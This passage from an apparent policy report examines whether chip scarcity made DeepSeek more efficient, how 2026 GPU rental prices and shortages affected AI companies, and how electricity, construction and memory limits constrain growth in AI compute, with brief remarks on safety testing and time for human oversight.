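| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 figures exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, as DeepSeek noted when it published them. They also exclude salaries. If V3's final run took the same share of development spending as the final runs that Denain and Wu studied (9.6% to 22.6%), the compute bill for developing V3 would be between $25 million and $58 million.

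The reported figure for the final run is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap, but the relationship between its compute and its size was the same as for other models.

V3 was also not much cheaper than the general trend would suggest. IAPS estimates that it matched the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, for roughly a tenth of the training cost. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 7 to 23 over 21 months. A tenfold saving is within that range, and some of it came from better chips. DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but the result can be explained without a special effect of scarcity.

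### The argument for scarcity

In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor explained why "Scarcity fosters innovation". A company that can always add more chips has little reason to use them efficiently, but Chinese engineers knew they couldn't reach the frontier by adding more of the best chips. Villasenor argued that if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, the export controls might be speeding up China's progress. The Diplomat similarly suggested that without the controls, Chinese companies might simply have copied the American strategy of investing massively.

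The LessWrong post *Compute Curse* extends the idea to the whole field by comparing compute to oil. Countries that find oil often do worse than those that don't, partly because the oil industry draws money and workers away from everything else. In AI, bigger models reliably get better scores, which attract funding, so research that is slower or harder to measure struggles to compete. The author thinks careful engineering has suffered in this way for decades, as programmers relied on faster computers to make up for wasteful software.

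According to the post, clever algorithms would be worth relatively more in a world with less compute. So would interpretability (research into how a model produces its outputs) and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should). If that is right, expensive compute would help oversight directly, because people would understand AI systems better.

The author calls the post "romantic speculation" and concedes that slower compute growth might just have meant less progress. The argument is also about relative returns, so the total amount of interpretability research might not increase. A developer short of chips might put all of its extra effort into efficiency.

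DeepSeek appears to have done roughly that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its next major model, says the design had become relatively complex because the company kept many components it had already tested. It also describes two techniques that keep training stable, but says the reasons they work "remain insufficiently understood". The compute curse argument would instead lead you to expect simple, well-understood systems.

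A reader of *Compute Curse* offered a more ordinary explanation for wasteful software. Engineers' time is expensive and compute is cheap, so companies sensibly save engineers' time. On this view, more expensive compute would lead to leaner software, but there is no reason to expect that software to be safer.

### Replies from supporters of the controls

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, citing small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google had used expert routing in very large models by 2021, so the technique did not come from a shortage of chips. RAND accepts that scarcity may encourage efficient methods, but adds that it limits the experiments developers use to find them. If scarcity helped on balance, startups with hardly any compute would lead the field. IAPS makes a similar point about universities, which have little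 compute and matter less and less to frontier AI.

DeepSeek itself behaves as if scarce chips hold it back rather than make it more disciplined. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The plan is risky. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips worked well for running models but struggled with training. Dolphin Research, in an analysis published in Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), expects the main difficulty to be communication and reliability across ten thousand or more chips, and says the full results may not be clear until 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek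 is going ahead anyway.

The natural experiment therefore supports a modest version of Villasenor's claim. The shortage probably affected which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, most clearly slow connections. It is much harder to argue that the shortage sped up DeepSeek's progress overall. *Will US Export Restrictions Work?* (Eichengreen, 2025) treats DeepSeek as one data point against the controls, but people noticed DeepSeek because it succeeded.

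### Who gains when efficiency improves

Efficient methods also help developers who need them less. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers afford to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the same budget.

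Suppose a leading company has 100 units of compute and a smaller rival has 10. The rival discovers a method that makes training ten times as efficient, and can now build what the leader could build before. If the rival publishes the method, the leader can use it to train a model that would previously have taken 1,000 units. The leader still has ten times the rival's compute, and can now train a more capable model than either company could before.

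DeepSeek published its methods, so a shortage in one country can speed up developers elsewhere who have no shortage, and leave less time for human oversight of their next models. It is unclear how far this happened, because the leading American companies rarely disclose which methods they use.

In describing the leader's advantage, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same access to new methods. But large companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries to themselves, both of which would increase the advantage. The advantage would shrink if performance reached a ceiling, where a better model is no longer much more useful.

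The access effect creates a second deadline for overseers. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many others. Governments can use this period to prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

If, as estimated earlier, algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 4.5 to 9 annually. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could then match today's best model in roughly 13 to 18 months. One additional discovery that doubled efficiency would shorten that by four to six months. Scarcity could therefore leave people less time to prepare by encouraging such discoveries.

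The critical period is even shorter for models with public weights. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V4, so others can have the same capabilities without training a model themselves.

### Chinese models in 2026

DeepSeek continued to improve efficiency with V4. On a text of a million tokens, the larger version of V4 needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, and 10% as much attention memory. But it took about three times as much compute to train as V3. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, and V4 has 49 billion active parameters and processed 33 trillion tokens in pre-training, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. IAPS had described the same pattern across the industry, with developers putting much of the compute they save into larger models.

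DeepSeek estimated that V4 still trailed the American frontier by about three to six months on reasoning tasks. A report by the Center for a New American Security, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), puts Chinese AI in general three to twelve months behind. That is a small lag for companies with much less compute, and efficiency is only one possible explanation.

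Some Chinese developers may have had better chips than US rules allow. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue examined the published weights of Chinese models. Training starts from random numbers that depend partly on the hardware that generated them, and traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. DePue found that the traces in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow these companies to buy. Traces in earlier models from the same companies matched the older generation that includes the H800. The evidence shows which chips generated the starting numbers, but only suggests that the same chips did the training.

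*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, that is about a million chips, compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, as Villasenor noted in the same article in which he credited scarcity. The more compute they obtained in these ways, the weaker their success is as evidence about the effects of scarcity.

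Distillation is another rival explanation. A developer who trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one gets some of its ability without paying for the experiments behind it. DeepSeek openly used this method to fine-tune small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by a version of its own R1. The resulting models performed better than the companies' own versions.

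It is harder to establish whether DeepSeek also distilled American models. DeepSeek says V3's pre-training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies including them on purpose. If distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, their low costs depend on the leading developers' large spending, and their progress would slow if the leaders' progress did.

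Nobody outside the companies can say how much each explanation contributes. The effect of the controls is also still changing. Experts told AFP that tighter American rules were reducing China's access to chips in the short term while giving it more reason to develop its own (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026).

### Whether efficiency leads to caution

DeepSeek was careful with its chips. Before training R1, it tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using its older A100s, and moved to the full-size model only when the results were promising. It also tested 8-bit arithmetic on small models first, and kept proven components in V4 "to minimize risk". The scarcity claim predicts this kind of selectivity, though American companies with many more chips also test ideas on small models.

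But DeepSeek wanted to minimize the risk of a failed training run. V3's pre-training occupied its cluster for almost two months, and a serious error could have wasted most of that time. A developer can be careful about avoiding such errors and still give little thought to what the finished model might help someone do.

No study seems to have compared developers with more and less compute on how much they test their models or how long they wait before release. The best available evidence is about what Chinese companies publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The companies published model-specific safety results for only 31 of these models, and had done so by the day of release for only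 nine. They may have run other tests privately.

DeepSeek's own record on safety is mixed. It trained R1 partly on 106,000 examples it had labelled safe or unsafe. A safety evaluation in an expanded version of the R1 paper rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when DeepSeek's separate risk control system was running. People who download the weights can run R1 without that system, and according to the paper, they could also remove the model's own protections by training it further. The V4 report has sections on efficiency but none on safety.

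DeepSeek did make one decision that helps oversight, even though it made R1 slightly worse at some tasks. R1 tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. Reasoning in a single language is easier for people to check, but DeepSeek's stated reason was that users prefer it, and the decision had no obvious connection to a shortage of chips.

DeepSeek does not appear to be releasing models more slowly either. It launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026 and released an improved version 37 days later. According to Huxiu, the update cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan.

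None of this shows that scarcity makes developers less cautious. Chinese companies differ from American ones in the laws they face, their customers and their publication habits, and the nine in the SemiAnalysis count include large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. A better test would follow one company as its compute became scarcer and record whether it cut safety tests or capability experiments first.

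## What AI companies did when chip rents rose in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran short of compute in the spring of 2026, as demand for their coding agents rose sharply. Their response tests the scarcity claim better than the DeepSeek case in one respect, because it shows how the same companies behaved once compute became scarce. They restricted what customers could use, and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. There is little sign that they cut research or slowed their releases. Almost nothing is public about what happened to safety work.

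The 2026 rise in chip rents is a worse test of whether expensive compute slows progress. Rents rose mainly because customers wanted more AI, and their payments helped the companies buy more chips.

### Rents from October 2025 to November 2026

A chip's rent depends on the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a short-term market for rentals of less than three months, a medium-term market for contracts of up to about three years, and a long-term market for four- and five-year deals. Leading AI companies dominate the long-term market, where a single deal often covers 24,000 chips or more. Most published prices come from the short-term market, although most of the money is in longer contracts.

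Rents for the H100 and the similar H200 rose, although before late 2025 most of the industry had expected them to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, became available. By March 2026 providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of chip, and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none.

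The table combines several measures. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers about one-year contracts, while Ornn calculates its index from actual rentals. Ornn's spring figures come from Tunguz (2026), and its November figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The May figure is from *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to Silicon Data's rival index. The August figures are from Digital Citizen's *nvidia a100 h100 and b200 rental prices rise*, and the October figure is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

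| Date | H100 ($ per hour) | H200 ($ per hour) | B200 ($ per hour) | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.70 | | | One-year contracts |
| Early March 2026 | | 2.03 | 2.31 | Ornn, spot |
| March | 2.35 | | | One-year contracts |
| Late April | | 3.15 | 4.95 | Ornn, spot |
| Late May | 2.64 | | | Silicon Data |
| August | nearly 3 | | 5.50 to 5.80 | Market reports |
| 7 September | 3.28 | | | Trading platform |
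| Mid-October | 2.74 | | | Transactions |
| 8 to 11 November | | 7.77 | 9.95 | Ornn, peak |
| 23 November | | 6.53 | 9.07 | Ornn |

These sources all report that rents rose, but they differ on how much. Ornn's figures show the rent of a B200 more than quadrupling between early March and 8 November. But Digital Citizen puts the January rent at just under $5, over twice Ornn's figure for March. In April, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* listed the B200 at $3.68, while some of Amazon's customers were paying $14. Asking prices can also overstate what customers pay. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53, but customers actually paid $2.74.

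Older chips rose less. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that the H100's rent had risen by nearly 60% in the year to late November.

The largest developers were partly protected from these increases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under contracts with terms of up to 20 years. If a company rents 90% of its chips at a fixed $2 an hour and the rest at a market price that doubles from $2 to $4, its average rent rises by only 10%.

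### What customers lost

In late March, Anthropic tightened its usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time (LongYield, *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis*, 2026). Scientific American reported that some of Anthropic's heaviest users began reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic also stopped some third-party tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. Its frequent outages were pushing some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026). In April, GitHub paused new sign-ups for its coding assistant, Copilot.

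Heim thought companies preferred limits to price rises because limits let everyone keep some access. By June, companies were doing more of both, tightening limits and moving towards charging for agents by the amount of work the agents do, according to R&D World.

A few weeks before the new limits, Anthropic had also reduced how much Claude Code thinks by default. This saves compute, but a shortage may not have been the reason. When users complained that Claude Code was performing badly, executives first attributed the problem to changes meant to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later blamed three separate engineering mistakes.

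Anthropic responded to the shortage mainly by seeking more chips. In May it agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, and said this would let it raise the limits for some Claude Code subscribers, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. By October its agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion.

### Research and safety work

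Anthropic seems to have kept most of its compute for research, since serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026. It could have relaxed its usage limits by moving chips from research to serving customers, but it did not move enough to end the shortage. A single six-month figure can't show whether research's share was rising or falling.

The effect on safety work is harder to determine because people outside a company would probably never hear about a postponed safety experiment, whereas customers post screenshots of a new usage limit the same day. An estimate based only on the visible cuts would therefore overstate how much of the shortage fell on customers.

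Safety researchers outside the companies may have suffered more. A small group that needs 64 chips for a month has to rent in the short-term market, where it pays the current price and may find nothing available.

### How companies chose between projects

Albergotti argued in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (1 April 2026) that the shortage was "forcing companies to stay focused". The main example was OpenAI's decision to close Sora and use the compute elsewhere. Meanwhile, OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had grown to four million developers a week. In November SpaceX made a similar choice and laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video generator (The Information, *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*).

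OpenAI's exit from video generation is some evidence that scarcity makes companies more selective. But other companies were expanding in video at the time, so the shortage cannot be the whole explanation. SemiAnalysis names image and video generation as a major source of chip demand early in the year, with products such as Seedance and Nano Banana growing fast.

OpenAI probably chose coding for its revenue, but coding agents also speed up AI research, so a company that wanted the fastest progress in capability might have made the same choice. The shortage may therefore have led OpenAI to move compute from a product that did little for AI research to one that accelerates it, which would shorten the time available for human oversight. None of the reported cuts was made because a project might be dangerous.

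High rents also changed how SpaceX used chips it already owned. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX first rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month, after technical problems connecting it to its other data centres. By November SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

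Because SpaceX could rent out spare chips, it became more disciplined about how it used its chips, as the scarcity claim predicts. However, Musk was trying to prevent waste rather than danger. SpaceX's researchers gave up chips that then went to two of the leading developers, so high rents may even have sped up progress at the frontier.

### The pace of releases

Companies kept releasing frontier models while rents rose. In the spring, SemiAnalysis attributed part of the surge in demand to Claude Opus 4.6. By late October Anthropic had also released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and its Fable model, all discussed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also kept rising faster than its earlier trend.

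The number of releases may overstate the progress. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked all three of those Opus models and that Anthropic went through a "rough patch" in the practical quality of its models relative to competitors. A lack of compute could have contributed, but so could many other things. With more chips, the companies might also have released better models or released them sooner.

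### Why high rents did not mean less compute

The effect of higher chip rents on research depends on why rents rose. Suppose a company spends $200,000 an hour to rent 100,000 chips at $2 each. In one case, growing demand for AI doubles every company's revenue and spending on chips, while the supply of chips grows by a third. In the other, revenue and spending stay the same, but a third of the chips become unavailable. The rent rises to $3 per chip in both cases.

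| | Before | Demand rises | Supply falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $2 | $3 | $3 |
| Company's budget per hour | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Chips the company can rent | 100,000 | 133,000 | 67,000 |

The company has more compute than before in the first case and less in the second. More compute does not guarantee more research, because serving customers may use all of the new chips. If the company used 30,000 chips for customers before demand rose and 70,000 afterwards, its researchers would go from having 70,000 chips to 63,000.

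Growing demand was the main cause of the rise in rents in 2026. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise 61%, from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Since rents rose despite the added supply, demand must have grown even faster.

Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and subtracting that from its half-year bill leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Even if the average price it paid had risen by 50% between the two quarters, it would have bought about 13% more compute in the second. Its main problem was finding chips rather than paying for them. Its revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, and Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand by October.

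Supply did cause part of the rise. Memory prices jumped in January, and server makers raised their prices by even more. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. 星島日報 mentions an analysis that attributed the later rise in H100 rents to tighter credit, which makes it harder to finance new chips. These causes are closer to the second case, but supply still grew, only more slowly.

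The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a treaty, a tax or a war cut the supply of chips, because developers would then have higher costs without the extra revenue.

### The fall in late November

SemiAnalysis had expected in its spring report that rents would keep rising, but on 24 November it told clients it was starting to see "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". SpaceX had cut the rent of small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, about what its largest customers were paying. This removed the extra amount that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce.

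Ornn's index fell too. By 23 November, B200 rents were 9% below their peak, H200 rents 16% and B300 rents 24%. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in the week to 28 November.

Rents on long contracts may have fallen further. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) cited a report by The Information that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. The head of the startup Featherless AI said it had signed three- to five-year leases at 20% below October's average. Musk said rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising, but SpaceX earns billions from those rents.

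Some AI startups also had spare capacity and were quietly trying to rent it out, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

Anthropic was not necessarily cutting back. At $5 an hour, 50,000 chips cost about $180 million a month. By comparison, IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once all the agreed capacity has arrived. An Anthropic executive told analysts that the agreement would not continue past mid-2027, while Musk insisted that Anthropic wanted much more.

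The fall had several causes. New American rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which left more chips for American customers in the short term. Borrowing had become more expensive. Delays in building data centres also reduced demand for new chips, but servers left unsold because no building was ready for them did not add to the compute developers could use.

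### What real abundance would look like

A few weeks of lower rents don't show that compute has become abundant. Ornn's rent for an H100 spiked to about $3.20 in the spring, then fell 18% to $2.63 by late May, but H100 rents were rising again by late summer. The H200's rent fell by slightly less than 18% in November.

Rents also have a long way to fall. The rent for a B200 would have to drop by about a third from its 23 November level to return to its late August level, and by 45% to return to its late April level. Rents would also have to fall for large multi-year clusters, which the leading developers use for research.

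Two or three quarters of low rents would be more convincing. By the middle of 2027, new customers will have had time to take the chips diverted from Southeast Asia, many of Nvidia's next chips should be in use, and Anthropic will probably have decided whether to keep renting from SpaceX. If compute is abundant by then, providers should have working chips they can't rent out even at lower prices, and AI companies should be relaxing usage limits and running experiments they had postponed.

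The effect of a fall in rents would still depend on its cause. If rents fell by 30% because the supply of chips grew, a developer with the same budget could rent 43% more chips. If they fell by 30% because investors lost confidence, and the developer's budget halved, it could rent 29% fewer. Only the larger supply would give researchers more compute, which might shorten the time available for human oversight.

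On 1 December, Platts, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began publishing daily rents for H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). These prices cover on-demand and interruptible rentals, so they will not directly show what the leading developers pay under long contracts.

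## Electricity and construction time as limits on AI computing

A chip can't add to the supply of compute until it has a building, cooling and electricity. Electricity makes up only about 4% of the cost of renting an H100, but getting a new grid connection can take longer than building the data centre. The leading developers' compute was still growing about fourfold a year in 2025, although researchers had predicted for years that limits like these would slow the growth of AI compute. There are still good reasons to expect slower growth by the end of the decade.

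In 2026 New York paused construction of large data centres, and lawmakers elsewhere proposed to do the same. Most supporters of these measures worry about local problems such as electricity bills. In its first years, a ban on new data centres would do little for human oversight of AI, because existing chips would keep running and developers could build elsewhere.

### From power plant to working chip

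Electricity travels to a data centre over high-voltage lines, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. A developer must ask the grid operator for a connection before building, and the operator must check whether its lines and the region's power plants can handle the extra load. Local officials must also approve the site. The chips come from a separate supply chain, in which factories make processors and memory and then package them together.

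The table combines waiting times from the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) with estimates that Epoch AI published in 2025.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places | Spencer and Singh |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | Spencer and Singh |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years | Spencer and Singh |
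| Very large data centre | 1 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years, including permits | Epoch AI |
| Tens of thousands of chips from existing factories | About half a year | Epoch AI |

A developer can wait for the grid connection, the transformers and the building at the same time, so the longest wait usually determines when a site opens. If the grid connection takes five years, the transformers three and the building two, the site opens after five years, and getting the transformers a year sooner would make no difference.

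Companies have still built some very large data centres quickly. SpaceX's Colossus 1 took 122 days. Epoch AI (2025) found that a one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, can take two years or less from the start of construction. That doesn't include any earlier wait for a permit or a grid connection.

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect to grids around the world, according to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. These projects include solar and wind farms as well as data centres, so the queues delay both new supply and new demand. In the United States, data centres' demand for power was growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, according to Arshad's *A 'mismatch in timing'* (2026).

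Some American developers plan to avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site. In a set of IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) counted 47 gigawatts of such projects. Satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. An AI data centre's power demand can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second, and without a grid connection the on-site plant has to handle those swings alone. Spencer and Singh calculate that developers therefore need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. Developers also need gas turbines, which are in short supply, so generating power on site may not be faster than waiting for the grid.

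A memory shortage also limits AI computing. The fast memory in AI chips takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each new generation of chips uses more of it. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027, and cite analysts who think memory makers can supply at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until then.

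The supply of chips could soon be a tighter limit than power. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that about 50 gigawatts of new data centres will open in 2027. They found more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites. Some of a site's power goes to cooling, so 50 gigawatts of data centres would need less than 50 gigawatts of servers, but probably more than 25. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry, and they mention an investor who expects only half as much construction. If their forecast is right, though, developers could have buildings and power ready in 2027 but too few chips to fill them.

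### Why availability matters more than price

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts when its share of the server, the network and the cooling is included. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs

1.4 × $0.08 = $0.11 an hour

In October 2026 an H100 rented for around $2.88 an hour, and electricity made up about 4% of that. If the price of electricity doubled and the data centre passed on the whole increase, the rent would rise to $2.99. Even a tenfold electricity price would raise the rent by about 35%, which is less than H100 rents rose in the year to late November 2026.

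Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing because data centres and their chips are so expensive. Spencer and Singh estimate that a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its chips, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power plant. The electricity to run one kilowatt of equipment continuously for five years costs about $3,500.

A delayed grid connection can cost a data center's owner much more than electricity does. A one-gigawatt site can power about 714,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Renting them all out at $2.88 an hour each would bring in $18 billion a year, and the electricity would cost $0.7 billion. A one-year delay therefore loses the owner about 25 times as much in revenue as the site would spend on electricity in a year. If paying four times the normal tariff for five years, an extra $10.5 billion, got the site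 connected a year earlier, the owner would still make more money, provided that the extra year's other costs were below about $7 billion.

A tax on electricity would have little effect on the pace of AI progress unless it were enormous, but a grid operator can stop a project by refusing a connection, whatever the developer is willing to pay.

### Forecasts that the growth of compute would slow

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned in the early 2020s that AI's use of compute could not keep growing at the rate of the previous decade. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, or about 5.3 times as much each year as the year before. CSET expected three constraints to slow this growth: the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of coordinating very large numbers of processors.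 It thought the slowdown might already have begun.

It was too early, as the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, although outsiders have little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. Investors were willing to spend far more than before. Five technology companies alone invested over $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. Engineers also learned to run sites with hundreds of thousands of chips.

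CSET's prediction that progress would come to depend more on better algorithms was closer to right. It fits Kaplan's account of the 2026 Claude models, though Anthropic was still adding compute quickly.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in AI compute takes longer than the last, because larger increases require more construction. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because they don't know whether it will be profitable. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting AI makes, and then decide on the next one. A developer who needs a few thousand chips can rent them almost immediately, but one who needs hundreds of thousands may have to build a data centre first, and an investment of $300 billion might require new chip factories.

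Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the AI. At the time, OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but these lengthening delays would push it back to around 2035.

The argument applies to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing at the old rate for another year or two if the developer moved chips to them from other uses. Delays could also be shorter than Epoch AI assumed, for example if companies apply for permits before they have raised the money, or if a government pays for everything up front.

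So far, growth has not slowed in the way the argument predicts. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this added power and better chips together increased the company's computing power about fourfold a year. OpenAI also planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, to $50 billion. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

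There is some sign that growth in sales of computing capacity is slowing worldwide. Epoch AI found that the new capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year after that. However, 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT.

The leading developers have grown so fast partly because they don't always have to build new data centers. Anthropic got computing power equivalent to 300,000 H100s by renting Colossus 1, an existing data center. Investors also soon saw evidence of returns, as Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

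AI companies can't sustain their growth indefinitely by renting other companies' data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's total. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

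Epoch AI's argument may therefore turn out to be right, but several years later than it seemed. OpenAI's own plans point to somewhat slower growth. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also forecast that growth in OpenAI's compute will slow from about 2028.

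Forecasts differ on how tightly electricity will limit AI computing. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA) projects that they will use 950 in 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that AI data centres in the United States alone will grow tenfold, from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would take more electricity than all American customers now buy.

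Compute can grow faster than its power supply because chips are becoming more efficient, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If AI-focused data centres tripled their electricity use in five years, or about 25% growth a year, compute could grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4). This method is only a rough guide, since it gives about 2.1-fold growth for 2025, when these data centres' electricity use rose by 50%, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled.

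### Data-centre bans and moratoriums

New York has restricted data centres more than any other American state. In early June 2026 its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for large data centres, along with measures to protect households, as French (2026) reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. In July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order creating a one-year statewide moratorium, the first in the country. By December state lawmakers, upstate residents and environmental advocates were pressing her to sign a law with stricter rules, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

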